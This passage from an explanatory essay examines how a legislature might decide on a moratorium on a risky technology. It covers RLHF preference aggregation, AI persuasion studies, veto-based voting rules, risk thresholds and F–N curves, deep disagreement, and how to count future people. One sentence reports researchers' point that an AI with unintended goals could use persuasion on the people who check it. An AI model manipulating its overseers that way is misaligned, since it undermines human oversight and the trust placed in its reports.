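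Checking the answer is even harder. If a system reported that citizens would support a 50-year ban after enough thought, asking them would not confirm it, because they have not done the thinking. Yudkowsky considered a "last judge", a person who could look at the outcome and veto it. The judge would catch an obvious disaster. But the more the system's answer improved on present opinion, the stranger it would look, and the judge might be unable to tell an insight from an error.

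A citizens' assembly is a modest version of the same idea. Real people do the learning and thinking, and they can say afterwards whether they accept the result.

### The vote inside a model

A legislature might skip all three jobs and ask a chatbot whether to ban the technology. The chatbot's answer would not be an average of everyone's opinions, even though the model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing. One reason is that companies train their models further on human feedback.

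In the usual method, paid annotators see pairs of answers to a request and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits these choices. The chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is then

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The company then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. When annotators disagree because they hold different values, the single score settles their disagreement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which voting rule this scoring is equivalent to. In an idealized case with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to set each score, the rule is the Borda count, so an answer ranks higher the more often annotators prefer it to another answer drawn at random.

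Suppose the annotators split as the five legislators did earlier, with three-fifths ranking the answers ban, allow, license and the rest ranking them allow, license, ban. "Allow" again wins, by 70% to 60%. Now suppose the model that drafts the answers produces four wordings of "ban" that annotators like equally. The score for each "ban" falls to 54%, but "allow" falls further, to 52%, so "ban" wins even though no annotator has changed their mind. As Halpern and colleagues explain, language models often produce near-duplicates like these, and the number depends largely on how developers sample from the models.

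Training can then exaggerate a narrow majority. If the model gives two answers equally often before training, the standard formula makes it favour the higher-scoring one afterwards by odds of e^(β × the difference in scores) to 1, where β is how strongly the company chooses to favour higher scores. A 55% to 45% split among annotators gives a score difference of about 0.2. With β at 20, the trained model gives the more popular answer 98% of the time. A legislator who asked the question 100 times would get that answer about 98 times, and couldn't tell from this how closely the annotators were split.

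*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls. A version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback assigned more than 99% probability to approving of President Biden, when the public was divided. That model is now very old, and the result does not show how current models would answer, but it does show how far training can move a model's answers from the spread of opinion among real people.

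Few people chose any of these rules. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) write that a few decision-makers make many of the important choices in AI development, and that people's conflicting preferences are usually combined implicitly or not at all. They propose opening each stage to collective decisions, starting with whether to build the system at all and including the choice of data and the training goal. That would give the public more say over what a model answers, but people would still have to agree on a voting rule.

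### Influence over the people it is meant to represent

A system that predicts opinions may also change them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere studied AI persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, later extended). They asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after an online text conversation with an AI or a human persuader.

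The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something non-political, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Of people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

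The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from how much they write. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was wrong.

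Among 2,782 people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid to sit through conversations of about 14 minutes, which few voters would do for a political campaign. So the study does not show that AI could permanently change a country's opinion, but a campaign in the last week before a vote on the moratorium would only need its effects to last until the vote.

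Persuasion also makes extrapolated wishes harder to identify. If citizens change their minds about the moratorium after discussing it with an AI, supporters of the result will call the change reflection and opponents will call it manipulation. The citizens' later approval can't settle which it was, because successful manipulation would also produce approval.

### When the technology is AI itself

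If the moratorium is on building more powerful AI, it would stop the same companies that could supply the forecasts, simulated voters and arguments. These companies would have a conflict of interest, similar to the one an expert from a tobacco company would have to declare before advising on cigarettes.

AI advice can be biased without anyone lying. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a debate have the best AI, its makers could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company could also influence a model's advice through its choice of annotators or training goals, without considering the moratorium at all. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, since an established company might welcome a licence that kept smaller rivals out. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that an AI with goals its makers did not intend could use persuasion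 to influence the people responsible for checking it. Their experiment shows that current systems can persuade people, but not that any of them has such goals.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It gives the example of a summer 2026 forecast that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Some researchers see these errors as a single run of bad luck, since advances in AI tend to come together. Others think the usual method of forecasting from past rates fails when progress is this fast. Telling a model to assume rapid progress apparently makes it raise all its estimates without working out what that progress would lead to.

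The best reply to these worries is that an AI adviser is easier to examine than a human one. Auditors could ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing one detail each time and wiping its memory in between, which they couldn't do with a lobbyist. For example, they could describe a technology with a 5% chance of catastrophe, call it AI in half the requests and a medical technology in the rest, and see whether the advice changes. They could also put the same request to models from competing companies, count the false claims in each answer and compare past forecasts with what happened. A legislature could require any AI that talks to citizens about the moratorium to write at human length and speed, a limit that removed the AI's advantage over human debaters in the experiment.

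These checks would catch many problems. Comparing models from different companies would reveal, as Du found, that they trade people's interests off in different ways. It would be much less likely to reveal a slant that all the companies share, and they might share one against stopping AI development by law, since each would lose something. Their models also learn from similar text by similar methods, so agreement among five of them may provide no more evidence than one model's answer. Adding a model from a public body or a university would help if its developers had a different interest and had not built it from a company's model.

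If a model recommends a ban more often for the medical technology than for AI, it could be biased, or it could be using facts about AI that the request left out. When the dispute is about facts, auditors can test this further by checking some of them. They have no such test for how many cures justify a 5% risk. A model could treat every technology alike and still favour Carla's weighting over Ben's.

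## Setting limits by consent and veto

The legislature may not have to choose between Ben's weighting and Carla's. It could ask which policies people can accept and rule out the rest, instead of looking for the best policy. If several remain, it could choose among them by an ordinary vote. It might also find that none remain.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) presents voting rules designed for this purpose. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they accept. Every accepted option must rank above every rejected one. Ben ranks a ban first, a licence second and no new rules last. If he expects the licence to bring the chance of catastrophe below 1%, he accepts both the ban and the licence. His ranking alone would not show that he accepts the licence, because someone who found it intolerable could rank the options in the same order.

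### Three reasons to rule out a policy

Dong and colleagues propose that society withhold consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it disproportionately harms a minority, or if a clearly better option is available.

An approval threshold screens out options with weak support by passing only those that at least a fixed share of voters accept. That share might be 40% in some settings and 90% in others. Dong and colleagues prove that a fixed threshold is the only kind of rule that meets four conditions. It judges each option without regard to the others, treats all voters alike, treats two options alike if every voter values them equally, and never drops an option because one more person accepts it.

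Under a threshold rule, it doesn't matter who objects or how strongly. If 70 of 100 citizens accept a policy, it gets the same score whether the other 30 are scattered and only just reject it, or all live beside the laboratories and consider it the worst policy on offer. A veto rule distinguishes these cases, because a group can block an option only if its members agree that it is among the worst.

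Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs to exclude any that are clearly worse than another. A voter counts in favour of one option over another if they accept the first and reject the second, or if they reject both but rank the first higher. An option that everyone accepts beats any option that somebody rejects, so if any options are unanimously accepted, only those remain. If none are, the rule keeps each option that beats or ties with every other, either directly or through a chain of such comparisons.

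This rule can give one objector a great deal of power. Suppose 99 of 100 citizens strongly prefer a light licence but could tolerate a strict one, while the last citizen accepts only the strict one. Everyone accepts the strict licence, so the rule excludes the light one.

### How large a minority can block

Dong and colleagues' two main veto rules weigh the size of an objecting group against how low it ranks the option. Let s be the number of people in the group, n the number of voters, a the number who accept the option, and b the share of all the options that every member of the group prefers to it. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, a group can block an option if all its members reject it and

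s/n > 1 − b.

This is the proportional veto core that Chooi and colleagues applied to group statements, except that nobody can help to block an option they accept. Under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, the group's members must again all reject the option, but the formula compares their number with the number of people who accept it:

s/a > 1 − b.

An option that nobody accepts fails automatically.

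Suppose 100 citizens consider five policies: a five-year ban, a two-year ban, a strict licence, a light licence and no new rules. The laboratories' neighbours reject having no new rules and rank it last, while everyone else accepts it. The neighbours prefer the other four of the five policies, so b is 0.8 and the left side of each formula must exceed 0.2.

| Neighbours | Majority threshold | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
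|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Passes | Blocked (30/100 = 0.30) | Blocked (30/70 = 0.43) |
| 18 | Passes | Passes (18/100 = 0.18) | Blocked (18/82 = 0.22) |
| 15 | Passes | Passes (15/100 = 0.15) | Passes (15/85 = 0.18) |

The smallest group that can block the policy is 21 people under the Disapproval Veto Core and 17 under the approval-weighted rule.

The approval-weighted rule exists because the Disapproval Veto Core always passes at least one policy, even if all 100 citizens reject all five. Doubling everyone's weight would block any option that a majority rejects, but it would also let 11 neighbours block the policy in the example. The approval-weighted rule gives majorities the same power without strengthening small groups as much. When there are few objectors, nearly everyone else may accept the option, in which case a is close to n and the rule works almost the same way as the Disapproval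 Veto Core. As the objectors approach half the voters, a falls towards half of n and their power nearly doubles.

The approval-weighted rule also prevents a new voter who rejects an option from helping it to pass. This can happen under the Disapproval Veto Core if the newcomer rejects the option but ranks it fairly high. The newcomer then enlarges the electorate without joining the blocking group, so the group makes up a smaller share of voters and may lose its veto. Under the approval-weighted rule, the group keeps its veto because the newcomer doesn't change the number of people who accept the option.

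Under either rule, the more policies there are on the list, the smaller the minority that can block one. With three options, a minority would need 34 citizens under the Disapproval Veto Core, or 26 under the approval-weighted rule, to block the option it ranks last. With ten options, it would need 11 or 10, and with more than 100, a single citizen would be enough under either rule. An official could therefore make it easier for the neighbours to block the option of having no rules by splitting the licence into several versions, as long as the neighbours preferred every version to having no rules.

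With a short list, these rules could help in the earlier example, where ten states each have a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a beneficial technology. If the states vote on three options, and any mistaken state rejects the best one and ranks it last, it takes three mistaken states to block that option under the approval-weighted rule and four under the Disapproval Veto Core. The chance of a mistaken block falls from 65% to about 7% under the first rule and about 1% under the second.

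### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on cases from five sources. In 319 cases, people ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could flag any as unacceptable. Another 60 used a survey of 301 people about who should receive a donated kidney, which the researchers applied to 100 imaginary patients at a time. In 60 more, 137 countries served as voters on how driverless cars should handle moral dilemmas. The others were 600 simulated elections and nine sets of ballots from surveys at political elections.

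| Source | Cases | Majority threshold passed an option that a minority could block | Disapproval Veto Core passed an option that fewer than half accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI responses | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Driverless cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated elections | 600 | 115 | 347 |

The approval-weighted rule did neither in any of the cases, and Dong and colleagues had already proved that it can't. The tests are more useful for showing how often the simpler rules fail. The majority threshold's failure rate ranged from zero to more than half. The tests also suggest that protecting minorities need not rule out many more options, since the approval-weighted rule let through about as many as the majority threshold did.

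These failure rates depend partly on how the researchers built the cases. They discarded questions on which nobody had flagged an AI response, so 50 in 319 overstates how often the problem would arise across all questions. For the kidney cases, they made up patients with randomly drawn characteristics and inferred which ones each person would accept from how much weight that person gave to those characteristics.

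None of the datasets concerns a ban on a technology. The theory also assumes that voters are truthful, and Dong and colleagues leave the question of how far their rules discourage lying to future work. In the 100-citizen example, suppose 17 people who work for the laboratories would accept a strict licence but prefer no new rules. If everyone else accepts the strict licence, these 17 can block it under the approval-weighted rule by claiming to reject it and ranking it last.

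### Limits on risk

A risk threshold, unlike a vote on policies, is meant to separate values from beliefs. The public, or someone acting for it, sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, and experts judge whether the technology exceeds it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how regulators already use such thresholds for other technologies. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk lies between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

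A limit on the risk to each person is not enough for catastrophes. Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. On average one person dies each year, but this could mean about one accident a year that kills a single person, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that all of them die together. Regulators distinguish these cases with frequency–fatality curves, or F–N curves, which show how often accidents kill at least N people, for each N.

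A regulator can draw two limits on the same graph. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains that risk is intolerable above the upper line and broadly acceptable below the lower one, and that operators must reduce any risk between them as far as is reasonably practicable. The steepness of the lines is a value judgement. Suppose a line allows an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 1,000 years. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the line allows an accident with at least 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years. A steeper line that cuts the frequency a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths would allow the larger accident only once in 10 million years. A society that chooses the steeper line treats one large disaster as worse than many small accidents that kill the same number of people in total.

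Applying limits like these to the moratorium would make Ana and Ben's factual disagreement irrelevant. If we extend the more lenient line to accidents that kill a million people, it allows one such accident every 100 million years. Ana puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.1% over five years, or about 1 in 5,000 per year, which is 20,000 times that limit. Her figure would also exceed a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, which treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable even for an accident that kills 1,000 people.

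The legislature could copy a limit from another industry and ban the technology without finding out whether Ana or Ben is right. But both would accept a risk of about 1% because they expect large benefits, and the copied limit would override that judgement. Koessler and colleagues note that greater benefits can justify a looser limit, although most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. The choice of which limit to copy matters because the yearly chance that regulators consider acceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

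The legislature would also have to decide what the limit covers. If it allowed each of the ten laboratories a 1% risk, each used its full allowance, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, which is above even Carla's limit. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic release and blast in rocket launches, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

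A threshold also depends on the accuracy of the risk estimate that experts compare with it. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but gives the company a reason to report a low figure. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for advanced AI too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They suggest using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which limit what a system can do before it needs further safeguards. Capabilities are easier to test than risks. Similarly, the legislature could turn a 1% limit into conditions that an inspector can check, but somebody would still have to judge how much each condition reduces the risk.

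A limit on deaths also leaves out people who object to a technology for other reasons, as Anna did in the earlier example. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of digital phrenology, the use of AI to try to read people's character from their physical features, which some people may reject altogether. People can express such an objection by voting on policies, but not by naming an acceptable number of deaths.

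### Whose limit to use

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) uses his work to argue that AI companies have taken over the decision about what risk is acceptable, without public deliberation. This criticism applies equally to the legislature's ten laboratories, which would set a limit for everyone an accident could affect.

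In Britain, the idea of publishing such limits for public comment came from an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, said in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines for the public, experts and Parliament to comment on. HSE later extended its approach beyond nuclear power and held a consultation. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that most comments were favourable. A consultation can reveal objections to a proposed limit, but people choose whether to respond, and there is no stated rule for combining their different limits into one.

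The legislature could ask a representative sample of citizens for their limits and take the average, but this would reward exaggeration. Suppose five citizens would accept at most a 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 9% chance of catastrophe. The average is 3.1%. If the most permissive citizen claims to accept 50%, the average rises to 11.3%, which is much closer to that citizen's true limit of 9%.

The median, or middle answer, is 1% in both cases. A citizen whose limit is above the median can't raise the median by naming a higher figure, and naming a lower one would either lower it or leave it unchanged. The reverse is true for someone whose limit is below the median. So nobody gains by lying, provided each citizen's preferences are single-peaked around their own limit. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) advises against averaging whenever people care about the outcome and can misrepresent their views,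 even if averaging would otherwise make sense.

Taking the median is the same as choosing the highest level of risk that a majority accepts. In the example, three of the five citizens accept a risk of 1%, but only two accept anything higher. If the legislature required 80% of citizens to accept the risk, the limit would fall to 0.5%, and citizens would still gain nothing by exaggerating. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 51 of 100 citizens accept a 1% risk and the other 49 accept none, the median is 1%, however much the 49 would suffer in an accident.

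Asking for limits doesn't fully separate values from beliefs either, since Carla's 9% depends partly on how many patients she expects the technology to cure.

### ARIA's search for a method

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has paid researchers to work on how a society could set such limits. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for two to six teams to work for up to 18 months. The call was part of a £59 million programme to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, which depend on someone deciding what level of risk is acceptable. ARIA sought ways for representative groups to deliberate about risk thresholds, and ways to decide when people's tolerance for risk can't be reconciled. It also asked how best to find out a society's own F–N curve, so that developers could use it to judge high-stakes AI.

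One answer to that last question could be to use the median. Each citizen would state how often they would tolerate accidents of various sizes, and the legislature would take the median answer for each size. If every citizen wants larger accidents to be rarer, the median frequencies will also fall as accident size increases, although they may not match any one citizen's answers.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists six funded teams, whose projects include legal research and tools for deliberation. Markus Brill, one of Dong's co-authors, leads the team on combining people's safety preferences, and the two veto cores came out of that project. The cores are a way to decide which options or levels of risk should pass, but the paper includes no survey of what risk the public would accept from AI or any other technology. ARIA planned a further £1 million to study how the programme's AI systems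 affect society, with a call expected around late 2026.

### When no option passes

These rules can leave the legislature without any policy, unlike a search for the best one. Suppose the three equal groups whose majorities went in a circle each accept their top two options and reject the third. Two-thirds of the legislators accept each option, so all three options pass under a majority threshold. They also pass under the Disapproval Veto Core, because blocking an option takes more than a third of the voters and each group has exactly a third. Under the approval-weighted rule, a group can block its last choice if it is more than a third as large as the groups that accept that option. Each group is half as large as the other two combined, so every option is blocked.

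The approval-weighted rule sometimes has to leave no option because it gives groups, including minorities, more veto power than is proportional to their size. Moulin, who devised the proportional veto core, proved that no rule can give every group more than a proportional veto and still always leave at least one option.

But even if the legislature's members block a ban, a licence and the option of no new rules, one of the three will still take effect. Which one depends on the law's default, which the members may not have voted on. The laboratories go ahead if the law permits whatever nobody has restricted, but the technology is banned if the law forbids it until people consent.

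Voters who like the default can take advantage of this. Suppose 41 of 100 citizens accept only having no new rules and rank a ban last. The other 59 accept both a ban and a licence, but reject having no new rules and rank it last. Under the approval-weighted rule, the 41 can block the licence because 41/59 is about 0.69, more than two-thirds. They can also block the ban, and the 59 can block having no new rules. If all three are blocked and the default is permission, the 41 get the policy they wanted, although a clear majority rejected it. This also gives them a reason to claim they can't accept a licence even if they can. If the default is prohibition, any of the 59 who prefer a ban have a similar reason to reject the licence.

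The same issue arises when a regulator decides. Koessler and colleagues suggest that when a risk exceeds a threshold, a company might have to notify a regulator, which could either be able to veto the project or need to approve it before it goes ahead. If the regulator can't reach a decision, the company can proceed under the veto rule but has to wait under the approval rule.

The best argument for making prohibition the default is that a legislature can lift a ban later but can't undo a catastrophe. This argument is strong when the possible harm is as large as Ben fears. But Carla could reasonably reply that delay also does irreversible harm, because patients die waiting for a cure. A ban that expires after a year would limit that harm, but anyone who wanted the technology allowed could keep blocking every alternative until the ban expired.

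The legislature could instead agree beforehand to use the Disapproval Veto Core whenever the approval-weighted rule leaves no options. In the case of the 41 and the 59, only the licence would then pass. Each side is large enough to block its last choice, but the 41 are too few to also block the licence. With the three equal groups, all three options would pass, so the legislature would need another way to choose among them.

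## When people disagree about what matters and who counts

A veto rule needs a list of voters, and a limit on deaths needs a decision about whose deaths count. People can disagree about these starting points as well as about the policy, and better forecasts or longer discussions may not settle these disputes. Philosophers call such disputes deep disagreements, a term from *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005), first published in 1985.

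### Disagreements that survive the facts

Fogelin thinks arguments work only when people share a background of knowledge, preferences and ways of checking facts. In his example, two people are shopping. One wants to buy the fish last, and the other says the ice cream should come last because it will melt. They can settle this with reasons because they know the same shops and both want the fish fresh and the ice cream frozen. They also agree on how to check facts, just as baseball fans who disagree about a player's statistics accept the record book.

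Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between framework propositions, the assumptions that people normally argue from and rarely argue about. Such a disagreement can continue even when both sides are consistent, unbiased and agree on the facts. A dispute can also be bitter or endless without being deep, since somebody may just be stubborn. Fogelin's main example is abortion. The two sides can agree on when a fetus's heart starts to beat, and even on the sanctity of human life, and still disagree about the fetus's moral status. Another example is the American dispute over racial quotas, where one side thinks only individuals have moral claims and the other thinks groups have them too. He sees no rational procedure for resolving deep disagreements, which leaves only persuasion.

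Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, distinguishes two readings of this pessimism. It could mean that framework propositions by their nature make rational argument impossible, or only that the two sides have too little in common to argue from. The philosopher Richard Feldman, who reads Fogelin in the first way, replies that people can assess framework propositions too, and that two sides can resolve a dispute rationally by both suspending judgement. But a legislature that suspends judgement on the moratorium still has a policy in effect, because the laboratories either go ahead or wait in the meantime.

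Ana and Ben's dispute over whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 5% is ordinary if they would accept the same tests. But if Ana trusts only accident records, while Ben trusts engineers' arguments about untried designs, they have no agreed way to settle the question, so even a dispute about a probability can be deep. Ben and Carla disagree about how many cures would justify a given number of deaths. Fogelin notes that differences in people's scales of preference can also produce deep disagreement, but Ben and Carla can look for a compromise because they agree that cures and deaths both matter. They could not negotiate over the number of cures with someone who thinks the research is wrong in itself.

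### Edited embryos and artificial companions

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, and descendants can inherit the changes. In summer 2026, two research teams described editing human embryos with a technique that changes a single letter of DNA at a time. The technique was less likely to damage chromosomes than the older method, but some embryos had a mixture of edited and unedited cells, and some edits altered the wrong genes, as Hunt reported in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026). South Africa held a national dialogue on the practice that October. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), the dialogue ended without a decision, and one of its main conclusions was that safety would not settle the ethical questions.

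Some of those questions may not be deep. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics, told Hunt she feared a future in which wealthy parents choose their children's genes and poor children can't compete. Many supporters of editing would dislike that future too, and may disagree with her only about how likely it is or whether public funding could prevent it.

The status of the embryo is harder to settle. CBHD's *Gene Editing, Potential Persons, and Eugenic Concerns*, an essay in Christian bioethics, defends the view that all human persons have full moral status from their biological beginning. Someone who believes this of embryos might welcome an edit that cured an embryo, but would probably oppose the research needed to make editing safe. Wits University explains that testing a few cells can't confirm that an edit has reached all of them, while examining every cell destroys the embryo.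 To find out whether editing is safe, researchers would therefore have to do what one side regards as killing people. A moratorium meant to allow time for that research would not be neutral between the two sides.

An essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argues that critics are too pessimistic when they say society cannot reach a broad consensus on heritable editing. It cites as a precedent the 14-day rule, which limits how long researchers may grow human embryos. But the consensus is only on the limit. People who think a day-old embryo is a person can accept 14 days as better than 30 without changing that belief. People who disagree deeply can therefore agree on a policy, even if neither side thinks it is right.

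Objections to AI may be similar. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of opposition to four uses of AI. For three of them (AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI), most opponents disregarded the possible risks and benefits, which suggests that their opposition was moral. If so, better forecasts would not change their minds. But the disagreement may not be deep in Fogelin's sense, which requires that a disagreement survive criticism. Some opponents of legal AI might reconsider after hearing from people who can't afford a lawyer.

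### Counting the living and the unborn

Disputes about who counts are especially awkward for aggregation because someone has to resolve them before it can begin. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) considers designers who want an AI system to follow society's values instead of their own. They still have to choose whose values to include (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Each choice can change the result, so the designers can't avoid imposing some of their own values. A legislature that consults the public about a moratorium faces the same choices.

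The choice of who counts can by itself decide the outcome. Suppose a technology gives each of the 8 billion people alive 1 unit of benefit but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. If each life is worth 50 units, the expected loss per person is 0.5 units. Counting only the living gives an expected net gain of 4 billion units. Now add 80 billion future people who would never live if humanity went extinct. With the same estimates of the risk and the value of a life, the expected loss rises to 44 billion units, and the technology produces an expected net loss of 36 billion.

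| Who counts | Benefit (billions) | Expected loss (billions) | Net (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| The living, and future people at half weight | 8 | 24 | −16 |
| The living, and future people at full weight | 8 | 44 | −36 |
| The same, if future people also gain 1 unit each | About 87 | 44 | About +43 |

The result changes sign when each future person counts a tenth as much as a living one. But as the last row shows, counting future people favours a restriction here only if they bear the risk without sharing in the benefit. The legislature would therefore also need a forecast of how long the benefits would last.

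The calculation makes three other assumptions. It adds up gains and losses to different people on a single scale, although Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how to set that scale. It treats never being born as a loss as large as dying. It also assumes that the 80 billion people would live if the legislature banned the technology, but something else might destroy humanity first.

Some people reject the whole approach. The economist Stephen Marglin wrote in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. In his view, future people matter only as far as living people care about them. The philosopher David Benatar believes that bringing people into existence can harm them but can't benefit them, so he would not count the missing 80 billion as a loss. Baum, who discusses both, warns that leaving future generations out could do them an extreme injustice.

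Giving future people full standing also creates problems. If each had a vote, their representatives would outvote the living by ten to one, and someone would still have to guess what they wanted. Baum sees a similar problem with giving AI systems votes, because people could create new voters by copying them. Baum later warned in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could also try to influence the result by changing who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide.

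### Votes, dollars and credits

Suppose the legislature avoids these problems by consulting only the 100 adults in a town where a laboratory wants to build. Sixty would each gain 1 unit of wellbeing from the technology, while the 40 who live next to the site would each lose 3. The losses total 120 units and the gains only 60. But a majority vote would allow the technology by 60 to 40, because votes record which side people are on, not how much they care.

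Economists often measure how much people care by their willingness to pay, the most money they would give up to get their way. Suppose the 60 supporters are rich and would each pay $10,000 for a unit of wellbeing, while the neighbours would pay $1,000 because they need their money more. The supporters would pay $600,000 in total for the technology and the neighbours $120,000 to stop it, so it goes ahead even though the neighbours have twice as much wellbeing at stake.

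It also matters whether we ask people what they would pay to avoid a danger or what they would accept to live with it. A neighbour with only $3,000 to spare can't offer more than that to stop the laboratory, but she might demand $1 million to accept the danger. If we ask what she would pay, we assume that the laboratory has a right to operate unless she buys it off, whereas if we ask what she would accept, we assume that she has a right to safety unless the laboratory buys her consent. Choosing the question therefore settles who has the right to begin with, which is part of the dispute.

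Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, lets people buy v votes for v², so the first vote costs 1, the second 3 and the third 5. If each vote is equally likely to change the outcome, someone who would pay three times as much for the result will buy about three times as many votes. When people pay in money, their votes are therefore roughly proportional to their willingness to pay, and the rich supporters again win by five to one.

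Giving everyone the same number of artificial credits removes this advantage. Suppose each resident has 100 credits to spread over several local questions. Each supporter spends 9 credits on 3 votes for the laboratory, and each neighbour spends 81 credits on 9 votes against it. The laboratory loses by 360 votes to 180. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a system like this in 2019 to rank spending bills.

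Credits work only if people can also spend them on other questions. If the laboratory were the only question, everyone would spend all their credits on it and the result would be 60 to 40 again. An equal allowance also gives someone with one desperate need the same total influence as someone with a few mild wishes. And money can still buy influence through bribery. One person who spent 10,000 credits would get 100 votes, but a laboratory that secretly paid 100 residents to spend 100 credits each would get 1,000 votes.

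Different ways of measuring the same value can give very different answers. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found yearly rates from −6% to infinity. If the 80 billion future people in the earlier example live 100 years from now on average, the technology produces a net loss of about 11 billion units at a discount rate of 1%, but a net gain of about 2 billion at 3%. So even a government that counted future people could allow or ban the technology depending on which study it trusted.

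Votes can also hide what kind of disagreement a society has. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows that two different populations can produce identical results when people compare options two at a time. In a mixed population, all six rankings of a ban, a licence and no new rules are equally common. In a divided population, half the people rank them in that order and half in the reverse order. Every two-way vote is a tie in both populations. But everybody in the divided population ranks a licence second, so it may be a workable compromise there. In the mixed population, a third of people rank it last. Asking people to choose a favourite from all three options would reveal the difference, because nobody in the divided population would choose the licence.

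### Values people refuse to sell

These methods assume that people are willing to trade one thing they value for another. But people refuse to trade some values, which psychologists call "protected" or "sacred". *Omission and Compromise* defines a sacred value as one that people treat as having an infinite or transcendent meaning that prohibits comparisons and trade-offs. People can treat secular values such as health or human rights this way too.

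Some evidence suggests that people who refuse to trade may be following rules rather than holding out for a higher price. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered people real money to give up their personal values and scanned their brains. Values that participants refused to sell were associated with more activity in regions that earlier research had linked to retrieving rules, which suggests that participants were not weighing costs and benefits. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes two studies in which people showed less activity in regions linked to deliberation when they said they would fight and die for sacred values. It warns that the researchers had selected participants for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to most citizens.

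Behaviour provides more direct evidence than brain scans do. In a 2007 study that Baum cites, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about compromises over issues they held sacred. Adding a material reward increased violent opposition to a deal, but opposition fell if the other side made a symbolic concession on its own sacred values. The legislature should therefore be careful about offering the neighbours money to accept the laboratory, since some might become more hostile.

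Protected values are also hard to include in a sum. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may ever pollute excessively and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. Giving both views infinite strength makes the total meaningless, while giving them finite strength misrepresents both people. Surveys of willingness to pay often treat a refusal to trade off such values as a protest answer and discard it, which leaves out some of the people who object most.

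Some protected values are less absolute than people claim. A citizen who says that no benefit can justify risking a life presumably still travels by car. Even if she sincerely refused to trade lives for money, she could not use that rule to decide on the moratorium, because both the neighbours and the patients could die.

### Voting on how to vote

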